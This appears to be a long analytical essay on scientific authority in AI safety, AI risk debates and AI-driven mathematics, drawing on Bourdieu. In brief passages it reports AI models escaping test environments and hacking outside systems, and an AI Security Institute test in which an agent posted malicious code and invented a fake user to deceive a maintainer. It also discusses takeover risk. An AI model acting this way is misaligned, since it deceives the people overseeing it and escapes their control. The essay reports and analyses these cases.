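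He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. She finds the problem very hard, has no results to show and leaves for another subject. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results and keeps his funding. After many such cases, the field consists mostly of people like Bob.

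Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems. He says they need about the skill of a "physics postdoc", and that physicists often see how to start on a problem when others don't. He would also have them form a community largely separate from the existing field, so that the field's incentives don't draw them towards easier work.

In the discussion of his essay, he explains that he values physicists mainly for the large stock of applied mathematics they know, which lets them notice when a problem resembles one from another subject and borrow the tools. He thinks self-study could provide most of this knowledge in principle, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In Bourdieu's terms, he is recommending the physicists' technical capital and habitus rather than their credentials, and presumably wouldn't mind if nobody knew where they had studied.

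Critics challenged his account of who enters the field, in which he blamed student clubs that attract typical science undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of its recent fellows were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Applicants most often came through personal recommendations, and student groups ranked sixth among the main sources.

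Others disputed his idea of what the hard problems are. Theorists disagree about this, so a brilliant physicist could spend years on the wrong problem. Another commenter thought alignment had become a serious subject only when researchers began to experiment on real models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had raised a similar doubt about aligning AI systems by mathematical proof, since nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuition.

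Amodei, Wentworth's own example, trained as a physicist and was one of the three people who proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. A background in physics evidently doesn't stop someone from choosing what Wentworth considers the easy problems. Wentworth could reply that he was describing a tendency, which one case doesn't refute.

In Bourdieu's terms, this is a contest over what counts as good work. If the field accepted Wentworth's definition of the core problems, theorists with a broad mathematical education would gain standing and people who run experiments on current models would lose it. One reviewer of the essay made a similar point, calling most of it a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-like approaches. That taste may explain why Wentworth finds the argument attractive, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

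A related proposal is to pay the world's best mathematicians to work on alignment, with Terence Tao as the usual example. One supporter argues that some of the best mathematicians might easily be more than a thousand times as good as an average researcher, which would make hiring them worthwhile even if success was unlikely. The same supporter finds it absurd that people in such a young field might tell Tao he wasn't a good fit.

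Yudkowsky rejected the idea in a 2022 essay. Mathematicians can soon tell whether a proof works, and he doubted that people who excel under those conditions would do as well where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. He also doubted that donors could judge the work they had paid for. Researchers in the TASTE study showed low agreement, which supports his second objection somewhat. But that objection applies just as much to the field's existing members, so it is a poor reason to prefer them to Tao.

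Money may not attract leading mathematicians in any case, since many of them choose problems they find interesting, and a large salary doesn't create illusio, the belief that a field's problems are worth pursuing. Some supporters have suggested presenting alignment as fascinating puzzles rather than as a duty. Physicists seem easier to interest. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a doctoral student in physics asked how to contribute, and someone with a Cambridge doctorate in string field theory invited offers of funding.

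### What can one example show?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French centre for AI safety, replied to Wentworth that the field had more or less tried this already and it hadn't worked. His main example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist famous for his work on quantum computing, who spent two years at OpenAI from 2022. Segerie thought Aaronson had done little for AI safety and had used techniques from his old field, which Wentworth calls "searching under the streetlight".

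Aaronson's best-known project there was a way to mark text so that its origin could be detected later. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p. A secret key assigns each word a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p). For example, a word with p = 0.8 and r = 0.5 has a value of about 0.42, and a word with p = 0.2 and r = 0.9 has a value of about 0.59, so the model picks the second. Over many choices, the model still picks each word in proportion to its probability, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, which anyone with the key can check.

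The method is elegant and draws on ideas from cryptography that Aaronson knew well. It helps identify AI-written text, which is useful against cheating and fraud but does little to make an AI system pursue the right aims. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it by August 2024. Segerie's description therefore seems fair, if a little harsh.

However, the example is a weak test of Wentworth's proposal. Aaronson isn't a physicist, and he worked inside a company rather than in a separate community of theorists. One failure would also be likely even if the proposal were good. Suppose that recruiting eminent outsiders is worthwhile if 10% of them make an important contribution and a waste of money if only 1% do. Each recruit then has a 90% chance of failing in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. After one failure, someone who started with even odds should still think there is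 a 48% chance that the proposal is worthwhile. After 20 independent failures, the chance would be about 13%.

Segerie would say that Aaronson was one of the most promising candidates, and a strong candidate's failure does count for more. If Aaronson had a 50% chance of success under the optimistic view and 10% under the pessimistic one, his failure would lower the probability of the optimistic view from 50% to about 36%, which is a noticeable change but leaves the question far from settled.

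Segerie had also organised a symposium on an alignment problem for medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École Normale Supérieure, which has produced many of France's leading scientists. The students who later succeeded in the field were those who cared about the problem, had read Yudkowsky's essays and were willing to share their work online, rather than the most brilliant. This is better evidence that talent isn't enough, although his recruits were students and Wentworth wanted people with years of technical training. The pattern may also partly reflect the field's insularity, since people who already shared its ideas would have won its approval more easily.

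The two men also disagree about what counts as success. Segerie thinks the most useful recent work includes proposed laws, companies' safety commitments and demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in AI models, none of which needs advanced physics. Wentworth wants a solution that would still work for systems far more capable than today's, so he could count a physicist's work as a success when Segerie would not.

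Larger programmes could provide a better test. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. One problem it lists is scalable oversight, which the institute describes as rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people can't efficiently judge. Complexity theorists have studied for decades how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger one, so some may have tools that alignment research needs.

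Research takes years to produce results, so the fund's first projects can't yet show how well outsiders do. The institute could learn more from them by recording the discipline and previous standing of every applicant, including those it turned down. Reviewers who didn't know the applicants' backgrounds could then compare the finished work of newcomers and insiders who had received similar grants.

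## Why do famous machine learning researchers carry weight in the debate on AI risk?

The outsiders who most changed the public debate on AI risk came from a neighbouring field, machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent very little time studying whether neural networks were dangerous, though they had worked for decades to make them work. In 2023 both warned publicly that people could lose control of AI, and politicians who had paid little attention to alignment researchers listened to them.

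### From research to public authority

Hinton and Bengio had earned strictly scientific authority in machine learning. For years most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students easily won a contest to identify objects in photographs, and the sceptics soon changed their minds. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had developed networks that read handwriting, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

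Stuart Russell's standing came partly from the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. He also has a claim to authority in alignment itself. He has warned about advanced AI since about 2014, and he and his colleagues showed mathematically that a machine unsure of what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. Other alignment researchers could check that result, and some criticised its assumptions.

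Hinton had no comparable work on risk when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about it. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). So he can't have earned his authority on the dangers by studying them.

A warning from someone like Hinton can still be good evidence, because he had reasons not to give it. Suppose an eminent builder of neural networks has a 50% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. For the head of an organisation founded to warn about AI, the probabilities might be 95% and 90%, a ratio just above 1. These figures are invented, but they show why the same warning can be stronger evidence from Hinton than from a campaigner. By the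 same reasoning, Hinton's later warnings add less than his first, since everyone now expects them.

All three men later gained institutional authority. After a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, Bengio chaired an international scientific report on the subject for about 30 governments, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI. Russell leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Hinton co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which organises public lectures in his name.

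### LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks fears of an AI takeover are badly overblown. Journalists often call all three men godfathers of AI, as Silicon UK's *AI Leaders Warn of Extinction Risk to Humans* noted in 2023. Because the three disagree about the risk, anyone who defers to their standing still has to choose which of them to believe.

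Commercial interest alone doesn't explain the disagreement. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, had an obvious reason to play down the danger, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar interests and publicly agreed with Hinton.

Hinton and LeCun start from a similar premise, that intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants. LeCun concludes that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, and he expects engineers to make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. Hinton concludes that such a machine may not want what people want. Who is right depends on whether developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, and whether they can correct their mistakes before one becomes irreversible. Experience of building networks is relevant to the first question but much less to the second.

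After some AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international body to set standards for isolating models that are good at hacking. LeCun didn't sign and, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), argued that the incidents were engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. They could easily be both, because a loss of control might well begin with an engineering failure.

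An observer can treat LeCun's dissent as evidence too. On the earlier figures, the likelihood ratio when a builder of neural networks doesn't warn is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If the observer initially puts the chance that the danger is serious at 10%, two warnings and one dissent would raise it to about 30%, provided the three men judged independently. If Bengio had followed Hinton, it would rise to about 15%. The three have known each other for decades, and LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, so their views are unlikely to be fully independent.

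### The open statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument, so readers could judge it only by who had signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the signatories by their credentials, which included writing standard textbooks, winning three Turing Awards and having the two highest citation counts in computer science.

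The third Turing Award winner among the signatories was Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography. The web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", but the press release lists his award beside Hinton's and Bengio's without distinction. This is a small example of conversion, in which a prize for one kind of computer science adds weight to a claim about another.

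The organisers said they collected names for a different reason, to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who privately worried about extinction might have feared that colleagues would think her a crank. Hinton's signature made that less likely, so the statement could have served its purpose even if it persuaded no one.

The scientists' influence is hard to separate from that of the executives who signed with them. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before Hinton and Bengio. Companies describing their own product as a possible threat to humanity may have struck readers more than the scientists' expertise did.

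The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement. So did the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoğlu, all Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement.

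The Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures for a ban on AI superintelligence by 2026, but no government has imposed one. The famous researchers seem to have been better at getting a hearing than at getting a costly policy adopted. They had competition even for publicity, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before Hinton.

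The condition about scientific consensus would give scientists considerable power over when the ban ended. This resembles the Copernicans' claim that people with the right competence should settle questions about the planets. But someone would have to decide which scientists count, and how many could dissent, as LeCun does, before there was no consensus. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, avoided the difficulty when he announced that "experts want to ban it", as though the signatories spoke for all experts.

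### Do famous names change opinions?

Similar warnings long predate these statements. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence was a bestseller. Still, two warnings in 2023 were received very differently. In March a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and the question drew laughter. Two months later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the statement on extinction by assuring the public that his government was looking at it very carefully. He hosted the summit on AI safety that November.

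Fame is only one possible explanation. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by air strikes if necessary, while the statement included no specific policy demand. Company heads had also signed it, and Sunak had met three of them the week before. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had shown millions of people what AI could do. Bostrom, a philosopher, also found a large audience without a famous computer scientist to vouch for him.

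Opinion polls don't isolate the effect of a famous name either. The 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll came before the statement, so the signatories' joint appeal can't have caused the result. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would give scientists a say, but not that Hinton or anyone else had changed their minds.

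The journalist Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives a rare first-hand account of the effect. He writes that he had been "distractedly reading" about the risks for some time, but that hearing two of the world's top AI experts made them feel more real and urgent. He already knew the general argument, so the speakers' standing may have made the difference. But a lecture is also more vivid than an article, and one journalist's reaction is weak evidence about the public.

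An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could show people the same warning, attributed to Hinton, to an unknown machine learning researcher, to a philosopher or to nobody, and ask how likely they think a catastrophe is. Another group could read both the warning and LeCun's reply. If Hinton's name works mainly because people assume that experts agree, most of its effect should disappear once they learn that an equally eminent expert disagrees.

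### The Hinton Lectures

Wells had been listening to the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto on three evenings in November 2026. Hinton hosted them and sits on the committee that nominates the lecturer, as the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) explains. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He has worked on alignment for more than a decade, so his authority in the field is strictly scientific. Hinton, a famous newcomer to the field, found a large audience for an insider, whereas in molecular biology insiders such as Luria had usually helped newcomers.

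Christiano opened by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance was about even if development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast published a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano told the podcast's host that he was speaking as a private citizen, but two headlines identified him by his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which he had only just joined: *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026). Most readers won't have heard of his research, but they know OpenAI, so his board seat probably carried more weight with the general public than the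 work that had earned it.

The two speakers' arguments also drew on their expertise to different degrees. Hinton asked how a person could supervise a much more intelligent system, and compared the task to a five-year-old supervising an adult. His listeners could judge that analogy about as well as he could. Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent posted malicious code on a public site. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code. Explaining how training might produce such behaviour takes some technical knowledge, and other researchers can examine the records of the test.

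### Does this authority reach AI ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased algorithms, often reject warnings of extinction as a distraction. They argue that speculation about the distant future takes money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Many of them are machine learning researchers themselves, and Hinton's understanding of neural networks is unlikely to make them defer to him.

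In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025, classified each by its keywords, and mapped the co-authorships. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, which suggests a real but moderate divide.

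They also found that the 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is weak evidence that a few eminent people hold the two communities together, because the same authors lay on 52.9% of the paths when the labels were random. Well-connected people lie on the paths to nearly everyone in any network like this, so most of the 58% has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

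The study doesn't show which researchers have authority on the other side of the divide. Two people can write a paper together without either deferring to the other, and Hinton can influence an ethics researcher who has never met him. Citations would be better evidence, especially if someone recorded whether ethics researchers cited the famous warnings to support a claim or to attack one.

Bengio's international report is perhaps the best attempt to appeal to both sides. Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias. Their criticism is a little unfair to Bengio's report, which has a section on bias, although someone from AI ethics would probably have given the subject more space.

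### Can the builders forecast the effects?

Knowing how neural networks learn should help a researcher predict what the next one will be able to do, but predicting how hospitals, voters or armies will use it requires other knowledge. A computer scientist who offers an opinion on those uses risks what Ballantyne called epistemic trespassing, which is passing judgment in a field where one lacks expertise.

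In the best-known example, Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected. A doctor wrote in The New Republic about knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

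The United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did then, but too few for the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives several reasons in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made imaging cheaper and faster, which has increased demand.

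Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and AI halves the reading time. Each case then takes 40% + 30% = 70% of the time it used to. If the number of cases stays the same, hospitals need 30% fewer radiologists, but if the number of cases grows by more than 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), they need more than before. An AI researcher is well placed to estimate how much faster the reading will get, but a health economist would know more about how radiologists divide their time and how the number of cases will change.

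According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton later said he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is reasonable for his forecast of what AI could do, but not for his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on what hospitals would do.

Experts in other subjects have similar trouble with prediction. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock then scored thousands of political forecasts and found that the experts the media quoted most were less accurate than their obscure colleagues. He later identified superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting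 world events, whatever their credentials.

AI experts, however, forecast recent AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

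| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
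| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Despite the experts' advantage, the researchers surveyed in 2024 missed the date for mathematics by almost three decades. Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking by 20 percentage points. Most of Todd's questions depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so someone who guessed right about that would have done well on nearly all of them.

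These results support listening to AI experts about what AI will soon be able to do, and perhaps expecting it sooner than they say. They don't test forecasts of risk. A researcher could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether a highly capable system would resist its developers. The one item about society, the effect on GDP and employment, doesn't show whether AI experts forecast better than anyone else, because most forecasters got it right.

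Experts on AI have one advantage over superforecasters in their access to AI companies' internal information. In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a warning about automated AI research with more than 20 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the warning drew on internal data from Anthropic, where the share of research and development done by AI with only light supervision had risen from 1% to 26% in five months. Outsiders can't easily check such a figure, so they have to trust the people who can.

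Forecasts of a takeover are also very hard to score. If Christiano is right that the risk over the next year is about 10%, the year will most likely pass without a takeover, as LeCun also expects. That outcome would favor LeCun's view only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (1/0.9). It would be more informative to compare their forecasts of smaller events, such as how often AI agents will escape from test environments next year and whether better engineering will reduce that number.

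## Is prestige now flowing from AI to physics and mathematics?

Bourdieu wrote in his 1991 essay that a scientific revolution overturns the social ranking of scientists as well as theories. Problems and methods that only minor figures had worked on become central, and so do those figures. AI may now be having this effect on physics and mathematics, whose members often carried their standing into newer fields.

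The claim that prestige now flows from AI to the older sciences can mean three things. AI may rank higher than before, scientists may be moving into AI to gain standing, or AI researchers may be gaining authority in physics and mathematics. None of these implies the others. For example, a mathematician might join an AI company for the salary and still think more highly of mathematics.

### The rise of neural networks within AI

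AI's history fits Bourdieu's description well. Neural networks were marginal in AI for decades, as Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières recounted in 2018. Most leading researchers preferred symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and logic. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published proofs of what the simplest neural networks couldn't do.

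A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Then each of the weights, a and b, has to exceed t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the perceptron should stay off, so t can't be negative. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer avoids the problem, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train one.

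The contest that Hinton and his students won in 2012 changed which skills were worth having. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Many of their rivals had spent years designing the visual features that a program should look for, such as edges in particular directions, but networks could now learn better features from the data. Within a few years, the rivals' expertise was worth much less, and experience in training networks was scarce and valuable.

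Hinton's group gained prestige because AI researchers changed their minds about what good work was. The group didn't change fields or borrow anyone else's prestige. Its rise doesn't show what physicists and mathematicians think of AI.

### The 2024 Nobel Prizes

In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. It gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

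Physicists disagreed about the physics prize. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard wrote that it was hard to see a physics discovery in the work. Hinton himself said that a Nobel Prize for computer science would have suited it better, if there were one. Defenders of the award pointed out that the ideas came from physics. Hopfield was a physicist, and in 1982 he described a network using the mathematics of magnets. Each unit in it has a value s of +1 or −1, and the network has an energy

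E = −(sum of w × s₁ × s₂ over all pairs of units)

where w is the strength of the link between the two units in a pair. If there are only two units and w = 1, the energy is −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. The network settles into a state of low energy, as a magnet does, and a suitable choice of links makes those states store memories. Hinton and his colleagues then added random fluctuations, using a formula that physicists had developed for molecules in a gas.

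The prize could therefore be a case of conversion, in which success in AI brought Hinton the highest honour in physics. Or the committee may have claimed a famous achievement for physics because the work used physicists' methods. Either way, AI seems to have risen in rank, since a physics committee would have had little reason to claim neural networks in 1990.

The 2024 Nobel prizes for AI work don't show that AI had overtaken physics in prestige. In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper argued that the prizes give AI researchers a powerful incentive, because most scientists care about their legacy. If she is right, AI researchers wanted an honour that the older sciences could give, so prestige was flowing from physics to AI. There is also little sign that physicists now defer to Hinton, who shared the physics prize, on superconductors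 or dark matter.

AlphaFold is a better example of AI researchers gaining authority in another science. Chemists and biologists had tried for about 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. They test prediction programs in a regular contest on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold won in 2020 by a wide margin. Its developers succeeded much as Delbrück had in biology. They weren't all outsiders either, since Jumper had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry.

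### AI under physicists' standards

Physicists' use of AI predates its current popularity. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, notes that particle physicists were using neural networks to recognise patterns in the 1990s, when most AI researchers still thought little of them.

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register up to 30 million collisions a second, too many to store. Electronic filters keep about one in 4,000, or 7,500 a second. Some of these filters are now neural networks that make each selection in less than 50 billionths of a second. Physicists check the networks against control samples and retrain them on real collisions. They also keep a small random sample of unfiltered events, in case the filters have a hidden bias. Before announcing a new particle, they still require a result so strong that chance would very rarely produce it.

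Gravitational-wave researchers are similarly strict, and test most new methods on old data before using them on a running detector. One AI system now picks out likely signals within seconds, but its developers had to build it specially for the task.

Smidt concludes that AI will become one of physicists' tools but will not "solve" physics. She develops such tools herself, so she has some stake in the idea that good ones need physicists' expertise. Still, her examples show physicists deciding which AI results to trust. AI has also begun to suggest which instruments to build. A German and American team used it to search for new gravitational-wave detector designs and found dozens that outperformed the planned next-generation detectors in simulations. Physicists and engineers will have to decide whether any of them is affordable.

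### The mathematics of 2026

AI has gone much further in mathematics.

| Subject | What happened in 2026 | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions | A short calculation |
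| Fermat's Last Theorem | In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days | Proof-checking software |
| Classification of finite simple groups | In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages, which dozens of agents had produced in 24 days | Proof-checking software |
| Riemann hypothesis | In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude | Proof-checking software |

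These achievements took different skills. Mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, so the agents put known arguments into a form a computer can check. The agents working on the classification also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials, such as x² + 3y. It held that if a certain determinant is a constant other than zero, another set of polynomials can always undo the function. A counterexample is a function with the right determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output, which makes it impossible to undo. Such a function was very hard to find but is easy to check. Howlett, in *The summer AI ate math*, describes the counterexample as short enough to fit in a tweet.

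The mathematician Timothy Gowers called AI's results extraordinarily impressive but noted that nearly all of the most celebrated ones were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He added that the models could find difficult proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern, needed a proof. If each number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the real count differs from that by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is a million here. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis.

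Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day, using several checking programs. Mathematicians normally need months to check a proof of this importance.

Software like Lean should make credentials matter even less in mathematics, since it checks an unknown author's proof by the same rules as a Fields medallist's. But it doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting, and reputation may still determine which proofs people study.

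Bourdieu expected a field to resist outsiders' credentials when its specialists can easily check its work. In mathematics, however, ease of checking helped AI companies enter the field. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) explain in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that computers can check formal proofs without human help, which gives developers effectively unlimited feedback for training their models.

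### What is a mathematician's skill worth now?

Howlett writes that any one of the big AI results of summer 2026 would have earned a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job a few months earlier. Shortly after the Jacobian counterexample, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had caused a crisis in the discipline's values.

The severity of the crisis depends on how much of mathematics consists of solving problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, thinks nearly all of it does. The Chinese outlet 量子位, in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), describes a post in which he said that his main research area would disappear if someone proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture. The whole community working on special cases of the conjecture and strategies for proving it would have to find new problems.

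In September, 25 Fields medallists took the opposite view in a declaration that Tao published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it almost certainly required new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying and teaching. Answers may no longer bring understanding if companies produce them much faster than people can absorb them.

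Bourdieu would have seen this as a contest over what counts as good work. If mathematicians come to value understanding above solving problems, leading mathematicians keep an advantage over machines. But the medallists would also be giving up a standard that has favoured them, since most won their medals by solving hard problems. Their position is also decades old. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes it from William Thurston, a Fields medallist who argued in the 1990s that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems.

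Collas also thinks that mathematics mistook theorems for its real product long before AI could prove them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Departments count papers and citations, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what mathematicians reward. He wanted the medallists to call for different rewards. A young mathematician can't rely on the medallists' standard until hiring committees give people jobs for explaining theorems well.

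Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts in the other response that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a difficult problem. He compares this to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and now takes no expertise. As an employee of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in this view. The comparison is also a poor fit for the medallists' argument, because mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, whereas a sailor only needs the ship's position.

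Skills that machines don't yet have may become more valuable. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said that mathematicians used to rely on their results alone, which worked until AI could produce results without showing how it reached them. He now puts more weight on describing what worked and what didn't. He also argued that engineers and physicists can use a field of mathematics only after someone has put it into textbooks.

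The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much of this work remains. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. But AI may learn to write good explanations of proofs before they finish, and this advantage would then shrink too.

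### Who gains the authority?

Successful AI systems don't automatically make AI researchers authorities on mathematics. Alpöge, who announced the Riemann proof, already had standing as a mathematician. So did Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, with whom he announced a result the same day on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. In early December 2026 its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute hadn't decided whether to pay, because the prize's rules came from a "pre-AI era" (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). If Alpöge gets the prize, the institute will be honouring a mathematician who used AI. Giving a mathematics chair to a machine learning researcher with no record in the subject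 would be much better evidence of conversion.

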